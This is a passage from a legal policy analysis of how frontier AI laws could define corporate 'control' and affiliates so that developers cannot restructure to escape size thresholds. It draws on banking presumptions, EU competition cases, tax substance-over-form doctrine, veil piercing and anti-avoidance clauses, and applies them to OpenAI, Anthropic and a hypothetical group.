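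Suppose P sells down to 6 percent of L's votes but keeps its licence and its right to name the chief executive. The Board would still presume control, because P accounts for all of L's revenue. The right to name the chief executive would probably also limit L's discretion enough to raise the presumption. If P held only 4 percent, the tiers would no longer apply. P would give up nearly all its dividends but could recover the money by paying less for the licence. An AI statute could close this gap by dropping the voting minimum for contracts that give an outsider a say over how a model is trained, secured or released.

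The rule also takes past control into account, unlike the state AI acts. If a company controlled another through votes or board appointments at any time in the past two years and still has at least 15 percent of a class of votes, the Board presumes that control continues, unless an unrelated holder has at least half of every class. P therefore could not immediately stop L's size from counting toward its own by distributing 80 percent of L's shares and keeping 20 percent. The presumption would not apply to a complete spin-off, because P would keep no shares.

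A company that receives a preliminary finding of control has 30 days to end the relationship, apply for approval or contest the finding. If the two sides dispute material facts, the Board must order a hearing or similar proceeding. Goodwin (2020), a law firm, says such proceedings are rare because investors treat the presumptions as bright-line rules and consult Federal Reserve staff before they invest. The Board encourages this by stating that it does not generally expect to find control where no presumption applies, though it keeps the power to do so. The presumptions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026.

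### The integrated enterprise test

Ball and Ramakrishnan named this labour law test as another answer to developers who split themselves up. Before treating separate companies as one employer, courts and agencies look at four factors:

1. How far the companies' operations are interrelated.
2. Whether they have common management.
3. Whether one of them centrally controls labour relations.
4. Whether they have common ownership or financial control.

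No single factor is decisive. The Supreme Court endorsed the test in 1965 in a case about a radio station in Mobile, Alabama. The National Labor Relations Board dealt only with broadcasters that took in at least $100,000 a year, and the station met that threshold only when its revenue was combined with that of its owner's other stations. The state AI acts treat affiliates' revenue similarly, but the Board also examined how the stations were run.

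Courts have often given the third factor the most weight, which makes sense in a law about employment. A version for AI would replace it with control over training and release. P, which owns 49 percent of L, would score well on interrelated operations, since L works only for P, and fairly well on management. The result would depend on who decides when L's models are ready, and an outsider might have to read internal messages to find out.

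Not every court accepts the test. In 1999 the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to use it to bring small subsidiaries under discrimination laws that exempt small employers. Under Judge Richard Posner's opinion, a parent loses the benefit of the exemption only if the usual grounds for veil piercing or successor liability exist, the group split up to avoid the law, or the parent directed the discrimination itself. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold could likewise argue that the legislature meant to spare small firms and that a rich shareholder does not make a firm large. The AI acts expressly count affiliates, which answers part of this argument.

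The test works best when a court is reviewing how companies have already behaved. A laboratory has to know in January whether it must publish a safety framework that year, and four factors without numerical thresholds give it little guidance. The factors would work better as a fallback than as the main definition.

### The single undertaking in EU competition law

EU competition law applies to an "undertaking", which means an economic unit, even one made up of several legal persons. When one company in the unit joins a cartel, the European Commission can fine its parent too, without proving that the parent took part.

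The leading case is *Akzo Nobel* (2009), which concerned a fine of €20.99 million on a chemicals group. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the European Commission may presume that the parent exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. The Commission need only prove the ownership, and the parent must then show that the subsidiary acted independently. The Commission had defended placing this burden on the parent by arguing that a company has all the information about its own internal workings.

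The Court of Justice of the European Union later applied the presumption to a parent with well under 100 percent ownership, in *The Goldman Sachs Group v Commission* (2021). Funds run by the investment bank Goldman Sachs had bought Prysmian, an Italian maker of power cables that belonged to a cartel. Outside investors had put up about two-thirds of the funds' money, and the funds soon sold part of Prysmian, keeping 84.4 percent. Goldman's own share of Prysmian's value was therefore roughly 28 percent, but it controlled all the votes. The court held that controlling the votes was enough, because control matters and ownership of the capital is only a sign of it.

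After Prysmian's stock market listing in May 2007, the funds' stake fell to about 46 percent, and by November to about 26 percent. The Commission could no longer rely on the presumption, so it relied on evidence of Goldman's actual influence. The board Goldman had appointed before the listing stayed on. Three of the ten directors were Goldman employees, and two supposedly independent ones had advisory or consultancy links with the bank. Goldman's people also sat on the strategy committee, and Prysmian sent them monthly reports. Goldman replied that five directors out of ten could not pass a resolution alone, but it lost and remained liable with Prysmian for a fine of €37.3 million. Macfarlanes' *When does an investor exercise decisive influence over a portfolio company* concludes from the case that a parent with less than half the shares can have decisive influence.

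A subsidiary can also be liable for its parent's infringement. A Spanish company, Sumal, bought two trucks from a Daimler subsidiary in the late 1990s. After the European Commission found that Daimler had taken part in a price cartel, Sumal sought €22,204.35 from the subsidiary. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) allows such a claim if the companies have economic, organisational and legal links and the subsidiary's own business has a specific link to the infringement, such as selling the products whose prices the parent fixed. The subsidiary can deny that it belongs to the same unit as its parent, but it cannot dispute the Commission's finding that the cartel existed.

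The second condition would be useful in an AI statute. Mondaq's *The Sumal Judgement* points out that one parent can now belong to several economic units, depending on the activity. If P owned a chain of shops as well as L, the shops would have no link to the model and would not be liable for L's failures. N, the sister company that bought the weights and now runs the model, would clearly have a link.

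The European test requires the Commission to establish, by presumption or evidence, that the parent actually exercised influence during a past period, while the American test requires the Federal Reserve to find only that a company could exercise influence. A frontier AI law needs the American approach for duties such as publishing a framework, because nobody can comply in advance with a duty that depends on how a shareholder later behaves. The European approach is fairer for deciding who pays a penalty.

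### Ball's draft and the undefined "control" of the state acts

A few months after his paper with Ramakrishnan, Ball (2025) put a version of the banking definition of control into a model AI statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Control there means holding at least 25 percent of the votes, having the power to name most of the board or its equivalent, or "otherwise exercising a controlling influence". California's definition of an affiliate, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also depends on the word "control" but leaves it unexplained, as do New York's and Illinois's.

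The difference would decide the 49 percent case. Under Ball's text P controls L and its revenue counts, while under the state acts P can argue that control means a majority. At 24 percent, with the licence and the chief executive, P could still dispute control under Ball's text, but a regulator could rely on the statute's wording.

Ball's draft omits the presumptions and hearing procedure that make the banking test predictable. The meaning of "controlling influence" would therefore be unsettled until the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the statute, made a rule or a court decided a case. The draft also measures voting interests as a whole, whereas the banking test applies to each class of shares separately, so the two can give different results when a small class carries special rights.

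His spending test also has a drafting error. A developer must publish a safety framework if its AI research spending reached $1 billion over the past 36 months, "aggregated with affiliates under common control". Suppose L spent $600 million and P, which controls L, spent another $500 million directly. "Under common control" describes companies with the same parent, so the test, read literally, leaves out P's spending and L falls below the threshold. A sister company's $500 million would have counted. Deleting "under common control" would fix this, since the definition of an affiliate already covers parents, subsidiaries and sisters.

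New York may be able to define "control" without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, and New York insurance law presumes control at 10 percent of the votes. The department would also be in a better position than the Treasury was in *Vogel Fertilizer*, because New York's legislature did not define "control". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) observes that New York's act closely tracks California's in many respects. A New York rule might therefore influence how California reads the same word, though it would not bind anyone there.

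### OpenAI, Anthropic and groups run by their founders

The two best-known independent laboratories both separate ownership from the power to choose directors, so they are good tests of a definition of control. Each has far more than $500 million in revenue of its own, so no reading of "control" would take either out of the upper tier. The definition still matters for deciding who else is responsible for them, and for smaller laboratories that copy their structures.

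OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 turned its operating business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose). Afterwards, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, so it controls the company under Ball's second condition and under the banking statute, but not under a 50 percent ownership rule.

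Microsoft is harder to classify because its 27 percent stake may not count as voting shares. If it does, Microsoft is a controlling company under both definitions, alongside the foundation. But the foundation alone appoints the board, and banking law defines voting securities largely by the power to choose directors. If Microsoft's shares do not qualify, it has only 27 percent of the equity, which is below the one-third threshold. A statute that uses a voting percentage has to specify which shares count as voting shares.

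The size of the stake can also change. Microsoft's 27 percent would fall below 25 percent if OpenAI issued new shares equal to a little over 8 percent of the existing total and Microsoft bought none. OpenAI has sold shares since the recapitalisation, so a regulator would need the current share register to determine Microsoft's stake. A drop of that size would not alter Microsoft's commercial position under the 2025 agreement, which gave it rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and committed OpenAI to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. If Microsoft had even 5 percent of the votes, purchases that large would very probably trigger the Federal Reserve's presumption of control.

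Britain's competition authority reviewed an earlier version of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under UK merger law from December 2023 to March 2025. It concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. An expert agency needed fifteen months to classify one well-documented partnership under an open-ended standard.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a special class of shares with no claim on profits and the right to elect a majority of the board. The trust controls Anthropic under both Ball's draft and the banking test. Its control is less secure than the appointment right suggests, because a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

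A list of legal forms can easily miss an entity like the trust. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "business trust", but this trust arguably isn't one, so it would have to qualify as some other nongovernmental organization. Illinois's definition happens to cover it because a stray comma separates "business" from "trust". New York's ownership disclosure might also omit the trust, because it lists owners by percentage and the trust has no economic stake.

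Anthropic's large corporate investors took the opposite kind of interest. Court documents reported in 2025 put Google's stake at 14 percent, capped at 15 percent, with no votes or board seats. Amazon has invested billions of dollars, largely through notes that convert into non-voting shares, and is a main supplier of Anthropic's computing power. The Federal Reserve's voting tiers would not cover a stake like Google's, and 14 percent is well below the one-third equity threshold. Only an open-ended "controlling influence" clause could cover such a stake, and a regulator would need evidence that Google or Amazon used its position as a supplier to affect decisions about models.

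| Relationship | 50 percent of shares | Ball's draft | Banking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | No | Yes, through the board | Yes, through the board |
| Microsoft and OpenAI Group | No | Depends on its share of votes | Depends on whether its shares vote |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic | No | Yes, through the board | Yes, through the board |
| Google and Anthropic, on the 2025 figures | No | Only with proof of influence | No presumption |
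| Elon Musk and Tesla | No | Probably, as chief executive and largest shareholder | Presumed, if the test covered individuals |

Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's votes but a much smaller share of its stock, so he would control the company under a test based on votes but not under one based on value. At Tesla, a test that considers the chief executive's job together with 5 percent of the votes would spare a regulator from having to prove Musk's influence from scratch. But the Bank Holding Company Act applies to companies, not individuals. A drafter who borrowed its wording would need to change "company" to "person" to keep the connection between a founder's separate businesses that the New York and Illinois acts now recognize.

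### The case against a broad test

Banks and investors made most of the objections to a low threshold when the Federal Reserve consulted on its rule. Many argued that it would discourage investment, particularly by banks in new technology companies. Some said the business tests treated influence over a contract as influence over a company. A customer that provides 2 percent of a firm's revenue can bargain hard on price without any say in who runs the firm. Others made the opposite objection, that the rule would let investors gain more influence over banks without supervision.

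The business test would affect AI start-ups more than most firms because they spend so much on computing. Take a laboratory with no sales and $300 million in yearly costs, of which $200 million goes to a cloud provider that also holds 6 percent of its votes. The provider accounts for two-thirds of the laboratory's expenses, far above the 10 percent line, so the banking presumption would apply. If an AI statute used that presumption to decide whose revenue to combine, the provider's sales would make the laboratory a large frontier developer as soon as it trained a model above the compute threshold, though the provider may have wanted only a customer and a modest return.

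A shared investor could also make competitors count as affiliates. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. That stake is small relative to Anthropic's value, but if a very broad test found that Microsoft controlled both Anthropic and OpenAI, they would be affiliates. Adding their revenue together would change nothing. But adding together the computing power of two smaller laboratories in that position could bring both under the law even if they had never worked together, and making them liable for each other's penalties would be hard to defend. The remedy is to combine computing power only when it goes into the same model or a joint project, and to limit shared liability to companies that take part in the work.

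It is uncertain how much investment a broad test would deter. The commenters who feared this effect were companies with an interest in a higher threshold, and the Federal Reserve expected no major effect on the industry, mainly because its rule followed existing practice. Controlling a bank also burdens an investor much more than being an affiliate under the state AI acts, which impose no duties on affiliates. Deterred investment becomes a serious objection if the statute makes controllers pay, as Goldman had to.

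Some commenters drew a similar distinction within banking. They opposed using one definition of control for every rule because control requires a single notice under one statute but brings lasting supervision under another. The Federal Reserve kept the definitions separate for the time being, which is a precedent for setting different tests for size and liability in an AI statute.

### Presumptions, exemptions and advance rulings

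A rebuttable presumption lets a regulator act on facts it can find in documents and leaves the company to explain why those facts are misleading. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a company in a banking case can submit a description of its relationships, copies of any formal agreements and its reasons the Board should not find control. Google could use a similar procedure to show that it has no vote on Anthropic's releases.

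European experience suggests that the right to rebut can have little practical effect. Covington's *Parental liability in EU cartel enforcement* (2018) calls rebuttal "a very difficult exercise". A parent has to prove that it did not influence its subsidiary, and board statements declaring the company independent did not help Goldman. In one case, the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission because the Commission had not properly explained why it rejected evidence from Air Liquide, a French gas company. Soulier Avocats, a French law firm, stresses that the ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the evidence was good enough. A statute should require the regulator to give reasons and should list facts that normally rebut the presumption, such as a contract that leaves training and release decisions entirely to the laboratory.

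Exemptions for passive investors deal with the easy cases. The Federal Reserve presumes that a company holding less than 10 percent of each class of another company's voting securities does not control it, unless another presumption applies. Its rule also lists ordinary investor protections that do not count toward control, including rights to notice of important events, to periodic consultation and to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. Investors respond to such thresholds. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve’s Final Rule on Control* says the rule gives much more flexibility to investors who keep below 5 percent of the votes, even with non-voting stakes as high as 33 percent.

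An AI statute that copied this exemption would encourage cloud providers to take non-voting shares and exert influence through computing contracts. The exemption should therefore depend on an investor's conduct as well as its votes. An investor would lose it if it gained a veto over training runs, access to unreleased weights or a right to decide when a model is released. Index funds need separate treatment, because a fund manager can end up holding more than 10 percent of many companies just by tracking the market. The Federal Reserve has faced the same problem in its rules on bank lending to insiders, and its proposed 2026 rewrite includes a fix for passive fund groups, according to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve proposes comprehensive modernization of Regulation O*.

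An advance ruling would help companies that remain uncertain. A start-up could send the regulator its shareholder agreement and cloud contract before closing an investment and get an answer within, say, 30 days, the time a company has to respond to the Federal Reserve. New York's financial regulator has the staff and habits for this work, but a state attorney general, who mainly brings cases, may not. The ruling should protect a company only if its arrangements stay the same and it disclosed everything relevant, which IPI Partners failed to do when it asked its lawyers about the Kerimov trust.

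## Looking past the paperwork with substance-over-form rules

A company that knows the terms of an ownership or control test can restructure itself to fall just outside it. Taxpayers have done this for about a century, and American courts responded by taxing arrangements according to what they actually do, a principle lawyers call substance over form. Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on related doctrines from company and bankruptcy law to deal with developers that split themselves up. Whether this works depends on how often courts apply those doctrines, and to what kinds of arrangement.

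### *Gregory v. Helvering*

Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But the Revenue Act of 1928 let shareholders receive stock tax-free in a "reorganization", and defined that word to include a transfer of assets from one corporation to another under the same shareholders' control.

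On September 18, 1928, Gregory set up the Averill Corporation. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her. On September 24 she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, and took the Monitor shares. She sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which would have left her with a much smaller tax bill than a dividend.

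Every step met the statutory definition, but Gregory lost at the Supreme Court in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Justice George Sutherland accepted that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and he put her motive aside. He decided the case on whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". She had not, because Congress meant the reorganization of a business and Averill had none.

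If P created L2 only to hold a half-finished training run for a few months, L2 would look much like Averill. A court would still need to decide what the legislature intended, which is easier in California than it might be elsewhere because the legislature recorded its aims in the act's findings.

### Collapsing a series of steps

Gregory's case also gave rise to the step-transaction doctrine, under which a court treats several formal steps as one. The Tax Adviser's *Step Transaction Doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only for the tax benefits. A court may ignore the stops. Judges have used three tests to decide when to do so:

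- **End result.** The parties intended the steps from the outset as parts of a single transaction.
- **Interdependence.** One step would have been pointless without the others.
- **Binding commitment.** The parties were legally bound to complete the later steps when they took the first. Courts seldom use this test.

Judge Brorby (1991), in *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc. v. United States*, applied the doctrine to a group that wanted to sell one supermarket and claim a tax loss on Weston, the holding company that owned it. The group owned 99.97 percent of Weston, and the tax code barred a loss when a parent liquidated a subsidiary in which it held at least 80 percent. The group merged Weston into the buyer's company and immediately bought back everything except the supermarket. On paper, it had stopped owning Weston before it received Weston's assets. The court treated the merger and the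 repurchase as one liquidation and denied a loss of about $2.35 million.

The group had relied on a 1956 case that the government lost. In that case, a company called Granite Trust also wanted to claim a loss on a subsidiary. It sold or gave away small blocks of the subsidiary's shares to fall outside an earlier version of the same rule. The court allowed the loss because the recipients really owned the shares, and nothing suggested Granite Trust had secretly kept an interest in them. As Brorby recounts, the court thought taxpayers could make the rule apply or not "as they choose" by taking the right steps.

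P's sale of 51 percent of L is closer to the Granite Trust case than to Weston. If the investors paid a fair price and made no side agreement with P, a court would have trouble ignoring the sale, even if P sold only to escape the law.

### The two-part test of 2010

In later cases, courts asked whether a transaction had real economic effects apart from tax and whether the taxpayer had a business reason for it. They disagreed about whether it needed both. Congress settled the point in 2010 by writing the economic substance doctrine into the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts only if it meets both conditions:

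1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

Congress also created a penalty for transactions that fail the test, set at 20 percent of the resulting tax underpayment. The rate rises to 40 percent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts on the return. A taxpayer who underpaid by $1 million would owe the $1 million plus a penalty of $200,000 or $400,000. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, taxpayers generally cannot use the usual defence of reasonable cause and good faith.

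Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, lost on both conditions in November 2025. He had formed two small insurance companies, and his medical businesses paid them just over $4.5 million in premiums, which the businesses deducted from their income. In the same years, the businesses paid commercial insurers between $68,000 and $106,000 a year for policies that covered many of the same risks. Patel's two insurers sent part of their premiums into a reinsurance pool and got much of that money back within a year.

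In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), Judge Jones wrote for a unanimous Tax Court that the money had moved in a circle and left Patel's economic position much as it was. The evidence of purpose came largely from emails. In one, his assistant asked "what the max is that we can pay into the captive", meaning his insurance company. His advisers had written a business plan to justify the first insurer after he had decided to form it. The court upheld the 40 percent penalty for two years because the tax returns did not contain enough information for the IRS to spot the problem.

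The discount for disclosure would be worth copying. A developer that told the state about a restructuring in advance could face a lower penalty if a court later disregarded the restructuring.

### When the doctrine applies

Congress limited the test to transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant" and told courts to decide relevance as if the 2010 statute did not exist. The Tenth Circuit judges in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) split over this wording.

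Liberty Global, an American telecoms company with a British parent, planned to sell its stake in a Belgian business to that parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. Its tax advisers had found that, under the 2017 tax law, some foreign earnings were not taxed if the foreign company had no American shareholder on the last day of its tax year, but could still support a deduction. In December 2018 Liberty Global carried out a four-step plan over four days. The first three steps reorganized the Belgian business and created $4.8 billion in earnings on paper, and the fourth was the sale. Liberty Global then claimed a deduction that covered the whole gain and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

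It admitted that the first three steps failed both parts of the test. It argued only that the doctrine wasn't relevant, because it had followed the tax code to the letter and used ordinary transactions such as forming a corporation. In April, two of the three judges rejected this argument and held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". They also looked at the plan as a whole, because otherwise any taxpayer could protect a scheme by including an ordinary step in it.

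Judge Allison Eid objected in dissent that this gave the government "a blank check". She would apply the doctrine only where the tax provision's own terms depend on economic reality, as "loss" and "indebtedness" do. The Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief rehearing Liberty Global v. United States* repeated her phrase and called the relevance requirement "an important guardrail". In August the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting.

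The dissenters pointed to *Patel*, in which the Tax Court had treated relevance as a separate step. The court decided relevance by looking for similar cases from before 2010, and found several about insurance arrangements. The *Liberty Global* majority relied instead on the purpose of the tax law. The government won under both approaches, but the Tax Court's would be hard to use in an AI statute, because there is no body of earlier cases on when a court should look past an AI developer's corporate structure. A legislature that wants a substance-over-form rule for AI developers has to specify when it applies.

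*Liberty Global* also shows why a general rule can be useful. The Treasury had issued a regulation to close the mismatch, but the trial court struck it down because the Treasury had skipped public comment. The government still won under the economic substance doctrine. The Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) defends the result and argues that the special penalty should apply even if the codified test does not, because Congress extended the penalty to failures under "any similar rule of law". The majority did not rule on penalties.

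### The government's record

The government has won most of the prominent recent cases but has lost several important older ones.

| Case | What the taxpayer did | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| *Frank Lyon* (1978) | Bought a bank's building and leased it back to the bank | Taxpayer |
| *Cottage Savings* (1991) | Exchanged interests in mortgages to claim losses | Taxpayer |
| *UPS* (2001) | Restructured the business of insuring customers' parcels | Taxpayer |
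| *Summa Holdings* (2017) | Moved export profits into tax-free retirement accounts | Taxpayer |
| *Patel* (2025) | Paid premiums to its owner's insurance companies | Government |
| *Otay* (2026) | Restructured a family property business | Government |
| *Liberty Global* (2026) | Created paper earnings before a sale | Government |

In *Otay*, an arbitrator had ordered two brothers to separate their Californian property businesses, and their advisers designed a restructuring that produced a deduction of nearly $714 million. According to the accounting firm RSM's *Tax Court Rejects $714M Basis Play in Otay* (2026), the court found the plan far more complicated than the separation required and disregarded it. The pre-2010 doctrine applied because of the transactions' age, so the partnership avoided a penalty by showing it had relied on detailed opinions from several reputable firms.

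Two more Tax Court rulings in 2026 imposed the 40 percent penalty. Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. Tax Court Upholds Tax Penalties Against Taxpayer’s Insurance Scheme* (2026) reported one in March against a married couple, and Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reported one in May against Curtis Kadau, an owner of a metal coating business. Both involved small insurance companies like Patel's, so three of the five recent wins concern the same kind of tax shelter. They provide little evidence of how the doctrine would fare against a new kind.

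Nobody can calculate a meaningful success rate from these cases, because the IRS chooses which to bring. Nelson Mullins says the agency used the doctrine sparingly for years after 2010 and became more aggressive only in 2022.

The taxpayers' wins have more in common, because either the transaction changed something real or Congress had deliberately offered a choice that depended on form alone. UPS, for example, had moved its parcel insurance profits to a Bermuda company and distributed that company's shares to its own shareholders. An appeals court found that this had real economic effects and a business purpose. P's spin-off of L would be structured the same way.

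### Applying the tax test to the example group

Suppose a frontier AI law contained the two-part test of 2010, with "duties under this act" in place of federal income tax.

| Change | Does it alter anything apart from the duties? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 split the training | No; the staff, chips and owner are the same | Disregarded |
| L sells the weights to N, a P subsidiary | Very little; the same people run the model | Disregarded |
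| P spins L off | Yes; L has its own board and must raise its own money | Respected if P had another substantial purpose |
| P cuts its stake to 49 percent | Yes; investors take half the profits and losses | Respected if P had another substantial purpose, unless a side agreement undoes the sale |
| K trains the model under contract | Yes; K is an independent business | Respected if P had another substantial purpose |

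The test works well against reshuffling inside a group, where the literal wording of the state acts is weakest, but much less well against transactions with outsiders. P could nearly always find a second reason for a spin-off, such as raising capital, and L would still drop out of the upper tier.

Tax remedies also work better after the fact than safety remedies do. When a court disregards a transaction, the IRS recalculates the bill and collects it with interest. The appeals court ruled on Liberty Global's December 2018 plan in April 2026, more than seven years later. Patel's case covered tax years as early as 2013. If a court took that long to decide that P had owed a safety framework, it could impose a fine, but the model would have been in use for years without the framework. The law needs a way to decide who the developer is while the model is still in use.

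### Doctors who split their practices

A dispute over doctors' pension plans in the 1970s resembles the AI problem more closely than the tax shelters do, because the doctors were avoiding duties to other people. American law gives an employer's pension plan tax advantages only if it does not unduly favour the highest paid. A doctor who wanted a generous pension therefore had to provide one for nurses and clerks too.

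Some professionals avoided this by dividing their practices. Thomas Kiddie, a pathologist, worked for his own corporation, which owned half of a partnership. The partnership employed the support staff, and the corporation's pension plan covered only Kiddie. The IRS argued that the plan had to take the staff into account. In 1978 the Tax Court disagreed, because a half share did not give the corporation control of the partnership under the rules for related employers.

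Lloyd Garland, a surgeon in a similar arrangement, won in Tax Court in 1979. The court held that the IRS could combine the staff of related employers only under the control rules Congress had written, and not by making a broader argument about the substance of the arrangement.

Congress responded in December 1980 with *Public Law 96-613* (1980), under a heading that referred to abuse "through the use of separate corporations". The law treats all workers in an "affiliated service group" as employees of a single employer. In the simplest kind of group, one professional firm is a shareholder or partner in another and regularly works for it, or regularly works with it for outside clients. Congress set no minimum stake for this kind of group, so Garland's half share no longer kept the staff out.

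A similar rule for AI could combine companies that have any ownership link and regularly work on the same model. P would remain connected to L whether it owned 49 percent or 4 percent, as long as the two kept working together. The rule would exclude passive investors because they don't work on the model. It would also not cover the contractor K, in which P owns nothing, or L after a complete spin-off.

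A specific rule closed the known gap within about fourteen months of Garland's victory, but professionals had other arrangements available, and Congress had to legislate twice more. In 1982 it extended the rule to companies that mainly manage a single other business and added rules for leased workers. In 1984 it gave the Treasury broad power to issue regulations against new forms of avoidance.

### Veil piercing and substantive consolidation

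Courts developed veil piercing as the general remedy for abuse of the corporate form. The details vary by state, but a claimant usually must show that the owner and the company did not really operate separately, and that treating them as legally separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Judges look for mixed bank accounts, missing records and too little money for the company's business.

Several scholars have counted how often claimants succeed:

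- Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 reported cases found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40 percent.
- Peter Oh's 2010 study covered about 2,900 cases and put the figure at nearly 49 percent.
- John Matheson's 2009 study looked only at claims against parent companies and found a rate of about 21 percent.

The last figure is the most relevant to P and L. All three figures are too high or too low by an unknown amount, because they leave out settled cases and claims that nobody thought worth bringing. Claims against a large technology company with competent lawyers would probably succeed less often than claims against the average defendant, since such a company keeps separate accounts and minutes and can afford to fund its subsidiary properly.

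Ball and Ramakrishnan cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) as an example of veil piercing, but the claimant lost that ruling. William Carlton held shares in ten companies that each owned two taxis and carried only the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the taxis sued him personally, and New York's highest court refused to let that claim proceed as pleaded. It said that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. A court could likewise leave it to the legislature to deal with a frontier developer that has no revenue.

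An attorney general may have an easier argument. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that a parent company could be liable for pollution at its subsidiary's chemical plant, either through veil piercing or directly if it had run the plant itself, though ordinary supervision of a subsidiary was not enough. If P's own managers directed the training run, the state could argue that P trained the model, without challenging L's separate legal personality.

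California's SB 1047, an AI bill that was vetoed, included a version of veil piercing. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliates jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure frustrated the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction. SB 53 has no such clause. The SB 1047 clause would have helped the state collect from P, but it would not have moved the duty to write a safety plan from one company to another.

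Substantive consolidation, the pooling of related companies' assets and debts in bankruptcy, is narrower still. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the *Owens Corning* case of 2005, in which the appeals court again refused the remedy. Banks had lent to the building materials company relying on separate guarantees from its subsidiaries, which pooling would have made worthless. The court limited consolidation to groups that had ignored their own boundaries so thoroughly that creditors treated them as one company, or whose affairs were too tangled to separate without hurting every creditor. Negotiated bankruptcy plans use consolidation more often than contested rulings suggest. Even so, consolidation would help a state only if a developer went bankrupt while owing the state a fine.

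### Written clauses in merger, platform and pension law

Some legislatures and agencies have written anti-avoidance clauses instead of relying on judges to supply them. Three examples outside tax law differ in their wording and in how often they have been used.

American merger law requires companies to notify the government of large deals and wait before completing them. Under a 1978 rule, the government disregards any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" this duty and applies the law to the substance of the deal. It has brought only a handful of cases under the rule. In 1996 the consumer goods company Sara Lee paid $3.1 million over a purchase of shoe care brands that, according to the government, it had structured to stay below the filing threshold.

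The best-known case is Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, which left no time for the waiting period. It sold the voting shares to a newly formed company for a token sum, while Canon paid about $6.1 billion for a non-voting share and options over the voting shares. Canon exercised the options once regulators had cleared the deal. In 2019 the two companies agreed to pay penalties of $2.5 million each. The clause let the government treat Canon as the buyer from the start, but the combined penalty was less than a tenth of one percent of the price.

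The EU's Digital Markets Act places duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. Article 13 forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below the size thresholds, and lets the European Commission designate them as gatekeepers anyway. It also forbids gatekeepers from undermining effective compliance by contractual, technical or any other means. No designation appears to have depended on the ban on splitting. In 2023, Apple argued that its App Store was five stores, one for each kind of device, and that only the iPhone's met the thresholds. The Commission treated them all as one service because they served the same purpose. It relied on the definition of the service, so it did not have to show that Apple intended to evade the rules.

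Pension funds have used their clause far more. If "a principal purpose" of a transaction is to evade or avoid withdrawal liability, the liability is determined and collected as if the transaction had not happened. Funds have won some of the reported cases and lost others. In a 1994 case over the railway company Santa Fe Pacific's sale of its trucking business, Judge Posner held that avoidance need not be the only or even the main purpose. The company had a real business reason to leave trucking, but it could still be liable for structuring the sale to avoid a pension debt.

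The same clause failed against the Sun Capital funds that split their ownership of Scott Brass 70–30. The appeals court reasoned in 2013 that ignoring the split would not make either fund an 80 percent owner unless the court also invented a purchase that never took place. A clause that only tells a court to ignore a transaction works when an earlier arrangement can take its place. P owned all of L before selling 51 percent, so a court could ignore that sale, but it would have no earlier arrangement to restore if several investors had set up the laboratory with stakes of no more than 49 percent each. The merger rule avoids some of this difficulty because it also directs the agencies to the substance of the deal.

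### Purpose or effect

All three clauses depend at least partly on why a company acted. The alternative is an effects test, which applies whenever a restructuring leaves a model with no covered developer or moves its developer to a lower tier, whatever the reason. The two tests differ in what a regulator must prove, how much warning a company gets and how they treat ordinary reorganizations.

Purpose is hard to prove unless the company has written it down or admits it. Patel's emails gave the IRS the evidence it needed, and Liberty Global conceded its purpose. A developer that had read those cases would be more careful, although a plan written afterwards to supply a business reason can count against it, as Patel's did. The outcome also depends on how much purpose the law requires. Suppose P spins off L partly to raise capital and partly to escape the yearly audit in Illinois. P would satisfy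 the second part of the tax test, because it has a substantial purpose apart from the duties. It would fail the pension test if avoiding the audit was also a principal purpose. An effects test would only require comparing the duties before and after the spin-off.

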